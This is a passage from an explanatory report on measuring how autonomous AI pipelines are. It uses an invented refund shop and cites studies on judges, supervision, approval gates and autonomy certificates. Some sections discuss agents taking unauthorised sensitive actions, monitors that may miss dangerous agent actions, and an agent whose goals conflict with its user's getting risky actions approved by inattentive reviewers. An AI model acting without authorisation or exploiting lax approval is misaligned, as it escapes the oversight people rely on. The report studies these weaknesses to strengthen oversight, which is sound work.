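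The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop theirs. The agents' methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents a researcher's idea to start from didn't improve the results. The comparison somewhat favours the agents because it sets their best methods against methods the researchers had to produce in one attempt.

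An agent with a good benchmark can try many ideas and keep whichever scores highest, so it doesn't need to predict which is most promising. The judges in *TASTE* have to choose before anyone has run the experiment. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that a model can take over the researcher's role well before the judge's. The refund shop has a similar advantage when a program can compare the database with an agreed outcome, but not when somebody has to decide whether a crack is old or new.

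### Errors that the worker and the judge share

A judge is most useful when it detects what the worker missed. If one model fills both roles, or if the two models were trained on similar data, the judge may make the same mistakes as the worker.

Suppose the refund shop's model planner opens the photos itself and handles 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. In 60 of those, it mistook old glue for a fresh crack. The shop can choose between two judges, both of which accept all 900 correct outcomes. One is unrelated to the planner and misses 20% of mistakes of every kind. The other is the same model as the planner and misses 90% of the glue mistakes and 20% of the rest.

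| Cause of the wrong refund | Number | Unrelated judge accepts | Same-model judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| old glue | 60 | 12 | 54 |
| anything else | 40 | 8 | 8 |
| total | 100 | 20 | 62 |
| reported success | | 92.0% | 96.2% |

The true success rate is 90%, so the same-model judge overstates it by more than six points. It would also distort a comparison with staff. If a human planner made 100 mistakes, none of them about glue, this judge would accept 20 of them, and the measured success rate would be 92%. The model planner would appear four points better than the person, though both were right equally often.

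Testing the judge on mistakes that people made would not reveal the problem, because the judge misses only 20% of those. Adding more copies of the judge wouldn't solve it. If three copies voted and their remaining errors were independent, the majority would miss about 10% of ordinary mistakes but 97% of those involving glue. It would accept about 62 wrong refunds, the same number as a single copy, because voting removes errors that vary between copies but reinforces errors that most of them share.

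People can also make the same errors as models. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research by AI agents could contain serious mistakes that neither the agents nor human reviewers notice. The reviewers would then be confident that an AI system was safe when it wasn't. The argument applies mainly to loosely defined tasks that are hard to check, and it doesn't require any agent to be dishonest.

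In the refund shop, a staff member who sees the same blurred photo may also miss the glue. A better check would use evidence that neither the planner nor the judge had, for example by asking some customers to send the lamp back.

### Auditing a judge

Since a new judge changes the measure of success, the shop should test it before using it to compare pipelines. One way to do this is with cases that people have already scored:

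1. Collect outcomes from every version of the pipeline that the judge will score, including those produced by models. Mistakes made only by staff are not enough.
2. Ask at least two people to score each outcome separately, without seeing the judge's verdict. Where possible, give them better evidence than the judge will have.
3. Record how often these people agree. If they agree on only 77% of cases, a judge that agrees with them 80% of the time may be as good as the test can show.
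4. Use half of the cases to improve the judge's instructions and the other half to test it.
5. Measure separately how many correct outcomes the judge rejects and how many wrong ones it accepts. Do this for each version of the pipeline and each common kind of mistake.
6. Change details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two answers or the length of an explanation, and count how many verdicts change.
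7. Try a judge from a different model family, and have people look at the cases where the two judges disagree, as well as a random sample of those where they agree.
8. Repeat the audit after changing the judge, the pipeline or the kind of claims, and especially after training any part of the pipeline on the judge's scores.

The fifth step needs many wrong outcomes. With 100, the shop could estimate an error rate of 20% to within about eight percentage points. If only one refund in ten is wrong, the shop would have to score about 1,000 randomly chosen claims to find 100 wrong ones.

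The judge's confidence is not a safe way to choose which verdicts people should check. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, human judges were right about 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75, compared with about 61% overall. But in one experiment, model judges with an assigned false belief reported an average confidence above 84 while choosing correctly less than a third of the time.

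Once the shop knows the error rates, it can correct the reported score. If the judge accepts a share s of correct outcomes and a share f of wrong ones, and reports a success rate of R, the true rate is

v = (R − f) ÷ (s − f)

If a judge accepts 95% of correct refunds and 40% of wrong ones, a reported rate of 0.60 means a true rate of about 0.36. If the judge actually accepts 45% of wrong refunds, the true rate is only 0.30. A five-point error in the audit can therefore shift the corrected rate by about six points, so the shop should report a range.

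## Removing the supervisor

While a supervisor approves each refund, the models only have to produce plans that a person can check. Once the supervisor leaves, they also have to notice errors, recover from them, ask for help when they need it, and stop. Ordinary claims rarely call for these abilities, so the average success rate is weak evidence of them. The shop can test them with claims made up for the purpose:

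| Ability | What the supervisor used to do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing errors | open the photo and see the old glue | The photo contradicts the customer's message. |
| Recovering | cancel a refund on the wrong order | The database already contains a wrong entry for the claim. |
| Asking for help | supply a missing order number | The claim depends on a fact that only the staff know. |
| Stopping | halt all refunds after a double payment | No plan can settle the claim, or a stop order arrives halfway through. |

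### Approving, being on call and reviewing afterwards

A supervisor can approve each action before it happens, be on call for cases the pipeline escalates, or review the work afterwards. Suppose the shop's models handle 1,000 claims and would get 100 wrong without help. They escalate 50 claims, including 30 of those 100.

| Supervisor's job | Claims the supervisor sees | Wrong refunds prevented | Time |
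|---|---|---|---|
| approve every plan (2 minutes each) | 1,000 | 70, if the supervisor spots 70% of mistakes | 33 hours |
| be on call (4 minutes each) | 50 | 30 | 3 hours |
| review a random sample (4 minutes each) | 100 | none, but finds about 10 | 7 hours |

Being on call takes the least time, but the supervisor sees only the problems that the models flag. The models detect nothing unusual in the other 70 wrong refunds, so the supervisor doesn't get a call. Reviewing a sample comes too late to prevent those mistakes, but it reveals that they exist. If 10 of the 100 sampled refunds are wrong, the error rate is probably between about 4% and 16%. A shop that moves its supervisor from approving refunds to being on call should start reviewing a sample at the same time.

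### Three levels of human authority

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HAS-BENCH*, ran the same tasks with different amounts of human involvement. The benchmark has 397 tasks in customer service, coding, research and bargaining. It uses the Human Agency Scale, relabelled A1 to A5, and the experiments cover three of the five levels:

| Level | The agent | The human |
|---|---|---|
| A1, full automation | cannot contact anyone and doesn't know that anybody is there | does nothing |
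| A3, equal partnership | can ask for information, comments or approval | answers when asked |
| A4, agent-assisted | can do the same, but needs approval more often and has instructions to give human input priority | also volunteers useful information at a fixed point |

All the humans were simulated, by GPT-4.1 in the main experiments. The same model was also the agent and the judge in the comparison of all three levels, which covered only coding and research:

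| Tasks solved | A1 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (115 tasks) | 39.1% | 52.2% | 63.5% |
| Research (30 tasks) | 13.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

In research, the agent solved only one more task at A4 than at A3, but its results changed on half the tasks. It solved eight that it had failed at A3 and failed seven that it had solved. Wu and colleagues attribute the losses to human input that came too early or distracted the agent. But the agent attempted each task only once per level, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

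The benefit of having a human available also depended on the agent. From A1 to A3, GPT-4.1's success rate rose by an average of 16.9 points across the six subject areas, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B didn't improve. Claude Sonnet 4 solved none of the research tasks at either level. At A3 it delivered a proposal for 87% of them but made little use of the available human. These models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for help. The gains are also probably larger than they would be in ordinary work, because Wu and colleagues chose and adapted the tasks so that human participation would matter.

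Each simulated human in the coding tasks had one of three personalities, which also affected the results. GPT-4.1's success rate at A3 was 21.8 points higher with the best personality than with the worst, a larger difference than the 13 points it gained by moving from A1 to A3.

In 35 of the tasks, the agent needed permission for a sensitive action. It avoided unauthorised actions in 51% of these tasks when the human could only answer questions, 54% when the human could only comment on its work, and 100% when the human could approve or block actions. So the shop's supervisor needs the power to stop a payment, not just to comment on it. However, these figures measure only whether the agent obtained approval, so a human who approved everything would also score 100%.

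### Extra collaborators and approval gates

Adding people to a pipeline doesn't necessarily make it more reliable. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) tested an agent on 38 questions about archaeological data, such as the century in which copper first peaked. The agent worked alone, with a simulated data analyst, with a simulated researcher, or with both. DeepSeek V3.2 played every participant. The study ran each question three times in each of 13 arrangements, for a total of 1,482 sessions.

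Some teams had approval gates, which meant that a particular participant had to approve certain actions before they took effect. Some had a shared plan, written before the work began, that listed who knew what, who was responsible for what, and what evidence the answer needed. In teams with both, the members used the plan to decide which actions needed approval and from whom. Scores range from 0 to 1:

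| Team | Neither | Gates only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent alone | 0.71 | | | |
| agent and data analyst | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| agent and researcher | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| all three | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

Without gates or a plan, the team of three did worse than the agent alone. In one session on the copper question, the data analyst asked for broader evidence, but nothing forced the agent to act on it. The agent chose the 9th century BCE, when the right answer was the 35th. In another session on the same question, the team had gates and a plan, so the analyst's check came before the final calculation, and the team reached a supported answer.

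Gates alone hardly helped the team of three, perhaps because the researchers had assigned the gates by type of action and the team had not agreed who was responsible for what. If the refund shop hires a second supervisor, each may assume that the other opens the photos.

Most of the differences in the table are small compared with their uncertainty, since each average has a standard error of 0.05 to 0.07. The rise from 0.63 to 0.76 is the clearest. The best team exchanged 18 messages per session and scored 0.05 higher than the agent working alone, but that difference is much less certain. The agent's answers also had better support in the data when it worked alone (0.28 against 0.23 on a separate scale). One model played every role, so the "experts" differed only in their instructions, whereas a real archaeologist might know something that the agent didn't.

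### How long to wait before asking

An on-call supervisor is useful only if the pipeline calls at the right time. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, Wang, He and Lu (2026) studied this with ten real people who had played Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools. Their agent first tries to solve problems by itself. It counts a failure each time it runs out of time on a step, and it asks a person for help when consecutive failures exceed a threshold.

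On one of the harder tasks, making a stone pickaxe, raising the threshold from 1 to 3 cut the human share of the total time from nearly 30% to 10%. Above 3, the success rate fell sharply because the agent could get into situations it couldn't recover from. On an easier task, making a wooden sword, the agent still succeeded every time with a threshold of 5. A single threshold for all the refund shop's claims would probably bring in a human too late for some and too early for others.

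The human share of the time can fall even if people do the same amount of work. Suppose a person helps for one minute during a five-minute task, a share of 20%. If the agent struggles for another five minutes before asking for help, the share drops to 10%, but the person still spends one minute. In the Minecraft experiment, human time also fell, but on the pickaxe task it levelled off at 50 to 60 seconds. The shop should report minutes of human work along with the percentage.

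The way the agent asks also makes a difference. On the hard tasks, Wang and colleagues compared three arrangements:

| Help available | Success | Human time per task |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10% | 0 |
| a person reads the agent's log and gives advice | 68% | 310 seconds |
| a model questions the person and turns the answers into a plan | 82% | 79 seconds |

The questioning model had learned from general question-and-answer exercises how to use an outside source of knowledge, without any training on Minecraft. The agent was fairly weak, partly because the researchers had removed its memory of earlier successes, so a stronger agent might gain less from help.

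Counting failures works in this game because an agent without a pickaxe can detect that it has no stone. When the shop's models refund the mended lamp by mistake, every step succeeds and the customer is happy, so no failure threshold would trigger a request for help. Random review is a better safeguard against such mistakes.

### Present but ineffective

A supervisor can approve every refund and still have almost no effect. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about the operators of industrial processes, explains part of the reason. Designers automate most of a job and leave people with whatever they couldn't automate, including rare emergencies. The operators get less practice, and watching a machine that is usually right exhausts them. They therefore need more training than before, even though they seem to have less to do.

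In the refund shop, a supervisor who used to handle claims will recognise old glue at first, but may lose that skill after a year of reading plans. The next supervisor may never have handled a claim.

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, makes this worse. People may follow a wrong recommendation or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A neat plan such as "fresh crack, refund £40" gives the supervisor a reason not to open the photo. Participants in the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment seem to have made a similar mistake when they trusted plausible but faulty plans.

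An ineffective supervisor also makes the results of staged replacement misleading. If the models succeed 90% of the time and the supervisor approves everything, the success rate will still be 90% after the supervisor is removed. The shop may conclude that its models no longer need supervision, when the result shows only that this supervisor had no effect.

To measure how many errors the supervisor catches, the shop can plant wrong plans among the real ones and block their payments separately. If the supervisor stops 8 of 20 planted mistakes over a month, the supervisor catches roughly 40% of errors like these. The planted plans should include convincing mistakes, since anybody would stop a £4,000 refund for a £40 lamp. The shop should run this test before removing the supervisor, and ideally test a model supervisor on the same plans.

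### When a middle level does worse

Having a person and a model work together may not be a safe compromise between the two extremes. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined the results of 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results.

| Human–AI combination compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
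|---|---|---|
| people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The 2024 figures come from an earlier analysis by the same researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI. In both analyses, people and AI together did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. For example, if staff get 80% of claims right, a model 92%, and the two together 88%, the combination is 8 points more accurate than the staff alone but 4 points less accurate than the model alone.

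A combination can do worse than both partners, as it did in the 1999 control task when a person and a system generated options jointly. These averages don't imply that this usually happens.

A supervisor can lower a good model's success rate by overruling it when it is right. The formula for judges in a debate (see "Replacing the judge") applies here. If the supervisor corrects half of the wrong plans and spoils 2% of the right ones, a planner that is right 90% of the time improves by 3.2 percentage points, while one that is right 99% of the time loses about 1.5. The supervisor stops helping once the planner is right about 96% of the time. A useful supervisor can therefore become harmful when the shop upgrades its planner, even if the supervisor's work hasn't changed. This calculation counts all mistakes equally, but the shop might still accept a few more wrong refusals to prevent one very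 large payment.

Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different sub-tasks, but they warn that this is only an association. The studies also varied widely, so the averages poorly predict how any particular pipeline will perform. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons had a result for AI alone, so most of the research can't show whether the human contribution helped. The refund shop needs results from both an all-human and an all-model pipeline to judge a pipeline that mixes the two.

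The analysis was itself largely automated. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the figures, while the researchers checked 30 papers at each of three stages. They describe these checks as too small to be a formal test of reliability.

### Two runs described as end to end

Some research systems already seem to work without a supervisor. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the company Explore Science that produced three psychology papers. Its agents developed the hypotheses, planned the studies, set up recruitment, analysed the data and wrote the papers. Each paper took about 17 hours of computing and cost about $114, excluding the roughly $4,500 paid to participants.

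*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that does machine-learning research. The researchers submitted three of its papers to a conference workshop with the organisers' permission. One received reviewer scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold for the workshop, which accepted about 70% of submissions. The researchers then withdrew the paper, as they had planned.

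People didn't write or edit the text in either case, but they did a good deal else:

| Part of the work | Psychology system | The AI Scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | supplied two mental tasks and a questionnaire | supplied the workshop's theme, and steered one set of ideas towards practical uses |
| Materials | provided a ready-made online experiment | chose datasets, such as photos of crop pests |
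| Permission | obtained ethics approval | obtained ethics approval and the organisers' consent |
| Ideas | left the choice to the system | chose 3 of 161 |
| Experiments | checked the settings, launched the study and monitored participants' messages | chose 3 of 30 attempts |
| Results | picked versions of figures, adjusted tables and reran the analyses | checked the code and chose 3 of 37 drafts |

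The psychology system could have launched the study itself with one more command, but the researchers kept that step manual so that a person could check the settings first. All three papers used the data that the system collected from 288 people for the first study, although it had calculated that the third study needed 566 participants.

Experts who read the psychology papers found competent statistics alongside false claims and contradictions, such as one paper that gave different participant numbers in different sections. The system had its own reviewing agents, which partly replaced the human supervisor. When Wehr and colleagues removed these reviewers from the planning, analysis or writing stage, one rerun in three failed completely. Yet the reviewers rarely corrected a false assumption once the system had adopted it. A person who checks the research question at the start may therefore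 prevent more problems than one who reads the finished paper.

Yamada and colleagues point out that The AI Scientist would have produced the same three papers without any human selection, along with many others at a higher total cost. This is true of the writing, but someone still had to decide which drafts to submit, and workshop organizers would be unlikely to welcome all 37.

A model might take over this choice too. Yamada and colleagues built an automated reviewer whose verdicts on conference papers matched the conference's decisions about as well as one human committee's matched another's. But on papers from 2025, it accepted 52% of the papers the conference had rejected. Using it as the final check would let many weak papers through.

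### A log of interventions

Claims that a run was autonomous are easier to check if the team has recorded every intervention. Each record could include the time, the claim, who or what prompted the intervention, what the pipeline was about to do, what the person looked at and did, how long it took, and whether it changed the outcome.

Wu and colleagues sort interventions by their effect, with three rules that apply in order:

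1. If the person decides whether, how or by whom an action happens, it is **control**.
2. Otherwise, if the person assesses or corrects existing work, it is **feedback**.
3. Otherwise, if the person supplies missing information, it is **clarification**.

"Don't send that message" is therefore control, while "that draft is too informal" is feedback. Here is part of an invented log for a day with 40 claims:

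| Time | Claim | Prompted by | Type | Pipeline's next step | What the person did | Minutes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:12 | lamp | routine approval | control | refund £40 | read the plan and approved it | 1 | unchanged |
| 09:20 | vase | routine approval | control | refund £65 | opened the photo, saw old glue and refused the claim | 4 | wrong → right |
| 10:05 | plates | request from planner | clarification | wait for an order number | found the number in an email | 3 | stuck → right |
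| 11:40 | mirror | routine approval | feedback | refuse the claim | pointed out a chip that the planner had overlooked | 2 | wrong → right |
| 14:15 | clock | time-out alert | control | retry a failed login | logged in and restarted the claim | 5 | stuck → right |
| 15:30 | bowl | routine approval | control | refund £30 | misread the rules and refused the claim | 1 | right → wrong |

The supervisor approved 34 other plans in a minute each, as with the lamp. A later check found that 33 of the 35 unchanged claims were right. With the four claims that the supervisor corrected, the pipeline got 37 of 40 right, or 92.5%. Without any interventions, it would have got the same 33 and the bowl right, for a total of 34, or 85%.

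The log also shows that being on call was a better use of time that day than routine approval. Being on call took eight minutes and rescued two claims, the plates and the clock. Routine approval took 42 minutes and improved the total by only one claim, since it fixed the vase and the mirror but spoiled the bowl. If a wrong refund takes 40 minutes to sort out, approving every plan took two minutes more than it saved.

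One day is far too little evidence for removing the approvals, but a few months of such logs would give the shop a reasonable forecast. The forecast is most reliable when the supervisor acts on a finished plan, because the shop can score that plan as it stood. When a person gives a hint halfway through, the shop has to rerun the claim from that point without the hint to see what the models would have done.

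## What a level shows about autonomy

When models fill most of the roles in a pipeline, it is tempting to call the pipeline autonomous. For the refund shop, the argument would go like this:

1. Models fill the roles of observer, planner and executor.
2. The list of roles is complete, so people do nothing that isn't on it.
3. The pipeline gets as many refunds right as the staff did.
4. The shop counted every intervention.
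5. The test conditions match real use.
6. So the pipeline handles refunds autonomously.

A table of roles supports only the first statement. The shop needs separate evidence for the next four, since any of them can be false without changing the level. The table also doesn't establish the conclusion about autonomy, because it shows only who does the work, and autonomy depends on who makes the decisions.

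### Roles, minutes and decisions

Suppose the shop has an awkward order database, so executing a refund takes longer than in the earlier examples. Staff used to spend 1 minute per refund observing, 2 planning, 6 executing and 1 supervising. Models then take over everything except supervision, which is three of the four work roles (75%) and nine of the ten minutes of human work (90%). But the supervisor, who used to glance at a colleague's plan, now opens every photo and looks up the rules, which takes 4 minutes. Human time per refund therefore falls by only 60%, from 10 minutes to 4.

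None of these percentages measures how much of the decision-making was automated. If the shop had automated only the executor's role, a model would have taken over 60% of the minutes the work originally took, but this executor just types in what the supervisor has approved. Automating only the supervisor's role would have covered 10% of the minutes, and a model would have made the final decision on every payment.

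The 60% saving also depends on the list of roles being complete and on the results being as good as before. To check, the shop randomly assigns 2,400 claims, half to an all-human pipeline and half to the pipeline with three models, and records all the human work. In the pipeline with models, one claim in ten gets stuck, and an employee spends five minutes rescuing it. Another employee spends ten hours rewriting the models' instructions. The all-human pipeline gets 95% of refunds right and the pipeline with models gets 90%. Each wrong refund takes 40 minutes to sort out.

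| Human work included | All-human, minutes per refund | With models, minutes per refund | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| the four work roles | 10 | 4 | 60% |
| and rescuing stuck claims | 10 | 4.5 | 55% |
| and rewriting instructions | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| and sorting out wrong refunds | 12 | 9 | 25% |

Models in this pipeline do the work that used to take 90% of the time, but the saving so far is 25%. It may grow once the instructions need less rewriting.

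Interventions also raise the success rate. Of the 1,200 claims in the pipeline with models, 1,080 ended correctly, including 108 of the 120 rescued claims. The supervisor changed the outcome of another 48, 42 for the better and 6 for the worse. Without this help, the models would have got about 1,080 − 108 − 42 + 6 = 936 right, or 78%, which is the figure to quote for how well the pipeline works by itself.

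Even a careful trial may not match real use. Customers can learn how the pipeline behaves, for instance from a forum post about which camera angle hides old glue. A supervisor who knows a trial is under way may check the photos more closely than usual. The amount of human involvement can also differ. CentaurBench ranks models separately on automating work and on assisting people, and the two rankings correlate only modestly. A shop that chooses its planner by testing models on their own may therefore miss the one that works best with a supervisor.

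People also make decisions that come before any claim, such as what counts as damage and how to measure success. King (2026) similarly argues in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that a model that predicts protein structures isn't scientifically autonomous, because people usually choose its problem, its training data and the measure of its success. Adam, a robot scientist that King's group built in the 2000s, did more on its own. It chose experiments to decide between competing hypotheses about yeast genes, carried them out with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. But its designers had built it to study yeast genes. Calling Adam autonomous is accurate only if that limit is stated, just as a driving level needs to be stated with the conditions in which the feature works.

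### What the companies' figures count

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own work AI does. These four, all from 2026, look comparable but measure different things:

| Company | Figure | What it counts | Who did the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% in August | research and development work that its Claude models led | Claude models |
| Anthropic | over 90% in September | code contributions that Claude wrote | the company |
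| Google DeepMind | about 88%, reported in October | code changes that a person had to steer or contribute to | the company |
| OpenAI | 46%, reported in November | research tasks of two to four hours that agents completed alone | the company |

The 26% estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also includes measures of how well Anthropic oversees its agents and how it allocates computing power. The estimate uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy) and is different from Hasan and colleagues' AL scale. Claude "leads" work at AL4, where it does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. None of the work that Anthropic measured was at AL5.

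Anthropic arrived at the number by sampling about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 (ITHome). It sorted the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest. Claude then investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

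So Claude was the worker, the investigator and the judge. Separate copies of Claude may still share blind spots, as when the refund judge missed the same old glue that the planner had missed. The documents could also lead any judge to underestimate people's contribution, because an agent's work is fully logged, but a researcher who talks a colleague out of a bad idea over lunch leaves no record.

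The share of work that Claude led rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the work was at the collaborative level or above, so roughly two thirds was at the collaborative level, one step below Claude-led. A modest improvement in the models could therefore raise the Claude-led share substantially, and so could a slightly looser reading of "only supervise".

The kind of supervision also matters. IT之家 reports that an automatic monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions in August before they took effect, and blocked about one in 47,000. Another monitor looked at finished work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week. Around 50 of these, or one in 2,000, went to human reviewers, though the staff who assigned the work may have checked it too. The low rate of blocked actions could mean that agents rarely try anything dangerous, or that the monitor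 misses most of their dangerous actions. Planted test cases could help show which is true, as they would for the refund supervisor.

Some outside checking has begun. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. Faster progress also doesn't show that the models are more autonomous, since a very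 good assistant could double a team's pace without leading any of the work.

Anthropic gave its figure of over 90% for code in an October securities filing. Its earlier essay, *When AI builds itself*, had put Claude's share at more than 80% in May. Both percentages measure how much of the code Claude wrote, and writing code is the executor's part of the job. The essay describes how employees progress from fixing a fault someone else has specified, to working out how to reach a goal, to deciding which problems deserve attention. Claude could write nearly all the code while people still chose every problem to work on.

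Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides direct evidence of how people and a coding agent divide decisions. It covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's agent between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well. These sessions were interactive, so agents that run unattended for hours probably make more of the planning decisions.

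A large share of the code doesn't imply an equally large gain in output, either. One guess, in a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is that engineers would be less than twice as productive with AI writing 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. Suppose an engineer still writes 100 lines a day and AI adds 900, or 90% of the total. If those 900 lines are worth only as much as 50 of the engineer's, useful output has grown by half, although the number of lines has grown tenfold.

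Decrypt covered Google DeepMind's figure in October 2026 under the headline "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet". About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. Both can be true because AI could write 95 of every 100 lines while a person gives at least one instruction in 88 of every 100 changes. One instruction and a complete rewrite would count equally as human involvement, so the 88% doesn't measure how much people did.

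OpenAI's figure measures whether agents succeed at a task without help, so it is closer to a capability score than to a record of how the company works. It is also an average, and success rates vary widely between tasks. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks in the software that runs trained models.

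All four figures come from companies' reports about themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, describes public evidence on the automation of AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information". Companies can also choose which figures to publish, and a reader who sees only "90%" may mistake it for a measure of autonomy.

### Autonomy as a design choice

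In the refund trial, approving all 1,200 plans took 80 hours, at 4 minutes each. The approvals prevented a net 36 wrong refunds, which would have taken 24 hours to sort out. If only time mattered, the shop would stop approving plans. It might still keep the approvals to prevent a single very large mistaken payment, or because the owner wants a named person to be accountable for the money.

Feng and colleagues also treat the level as the developer's choice, however capable the agent is. They see good reasons to choose a low level, such as letting people practise a skill they want to keep. The top level may be justified where the agent can't affect the outside world, or where users' involvement would make the results worse.

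They propose autonomy certificates as a way to communicate this choice. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions and tools and the surroundings in which it works. The procedure has four parts:

1. The developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent stays at or below a certain level.
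2. The outside body runs its own private tests. It could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company.
3. If the agent passes, the body issues the certificate, which other developers and agents can read. If not, the developer revises the agent or the case.
4. The developer renews the certificate after changing the agent or its surroundings.

A certificate would help testers decide what to examine. They might concentrate on long-term planning for an L4 or L5 agent, and on whether an L2 or L3 agent asks for feedback at the right time. The certificate would also help developers combine agents. A team of only L1 agents would stall because each would be waiting for instructions, while L5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or debug the system.

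An upper limit is hard to prove by testing, though. If the refund pipeline makes no unapproved payments in 300 test claims, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the rule of thumb that the upper 95% limit is 3 divided by the number of trials. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the shop would need about 30,000 trials without an unapproved payment. A better approach would be to make the payment software reject any payment without the supervisor's approval, and have the certifier inspect that software. This is straightforward for payments but harder when the agent itself has to recognise which actions are consequential, a difficulty that Feng and colleagues acknowledge.

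A certificate also can't guarantee that the approver pays attention. Feng and colleagues worry that people will approve actions without reading them, and that an agent whose goals conflict with its user's could exploit this to get risky actions approved. They consider an L4 agent that can earn money after one click about as risky as an L5 agent that can do so alone, and argue from this that safety rules should examine more than whether an agent succeeds unaided. The comparison also implies that an L4 certificate offers little protection unless somebody tests the approver too.

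Renewing certificates could burden ordinary businesses. A shop that edits its models' instructions every week would need a new certificate every week, unless the certifier treated most edits as minor. Feng and colleagues allow for a quicker review of small updates. Somebody would still have to decide which updates are small, and adding even a single sentence can make a planner stop asking questions.

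Autonomy and capability are also not completely separate. If the shop installs a better planner and stuck claims fall from 120 to 12, the supervisor will still approve every plan, but staff will have far fewer claims to rescue. The level stays the same because the design hasn't changed. A certificate would record what the pipeline is permitted to do, but not that it now needs less help.

Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy with an "assisted evaluation", which gives an agent more and more help until it passes a chosen success rate. The helper, a person or another model, logs any help it gives. Starting with no help could take five rounds for an L1 agent, so testers might instead start at the level they expect and adjust the help up or down.

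The refund trial shows how much the level depends on the pass mark. The models got 78% right alone and 90% with approvals and rescues, both L4 kinds of help. With a pass mark of 75%, the pipeline would be at L5. With 85%, it would be at L4, and with 95%, it would need more help and be at L3 or below. Reporting both success rates avoids this problem and takes no extra work. The shop should also use new claims or different helpers in each round.

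### One level or a profile

A single level is useful because a customer can compare ten products by it, a regulator can attach a rule to it, and anyone can follow it from year to year. Anthropic's rise from under 1% to 26% would be much harder to notice in 378 separate grades. A single level can also be harder to manipulate than a long table, because a company can advertise whichever row of a table looks best.

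The main weakness of a single level is that different parts of the same job can be at very different levels. In *ZGCM-1*, the ZGCM Team (2026) used AI agents throughout the development of its own small language model (about 7 billion parameters), from preparing data to deployment. Nine core contributors then rated how autonomous the agents had been. Running experiments, monitoring and deployment scored higher than designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms, because the design tasks depended more on human judgment.

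This pattern matters for judging whether agents could develop the next model without people, and a single grade for the whole project would have hidden it. The paper's summary implies more autonomy than the ratings do, describing "agent swarms" that "autonomously manage" the computing cluster, the data and the diagnostic tests, while its introduction calls the agents researcher-directed. The raters knew more than outsiders about what people had done behind the scenes, but there were only nine of them, and they were judging a workflow they had helped to build.

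For the refund shop, a profile by role is more useful, since the shop can change one role at a time. If it also needs a headline figure, it should derive one from the profile using a rule that suits the purpose. It shouldn't average the levels, because the result would be as meaningless as a driving Level 2.5. If the question is about risk, the shop could report the highest level at which the pipeline makes any consequential decision. Suppose the supervisor continues to approve payments, but the shop starts sending out refusals automatically. Humans still control most of the money, but the pipeline can now wrongly turn away a customer without anybody noticing, so the headline should rise from L4 to L5. If the question is about staffing, human minutes per refund would be a better headline than any level.

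### A reporting template

The template below combines the profile with the evidence for each step of the inference. The entries are for the invented refund trial.

| Item | What to report | Refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | models, instructions, tools and dates | one model in three roles; instructions and order database as of November |
| Conditions | kinds of case, how chosen, and differences from real use | 2,400 real claims, assigned at random to two pipelines; staff knew about the trial |
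| Who does the work | the holder of every role, including jobs missing from the diagram | models: observer, planner, executor; people: supervisor, rescuer, prompt writer |
| Who decides | who proposes, approves, can stop the work and sets the rules | planner proposes; supervisor approves or stops every plan; owner sets the rules |
| Success | rate with its uncertainty, and the all-human baseline | 90% ± 1.7 points; staff 95% ± 1.2 points |
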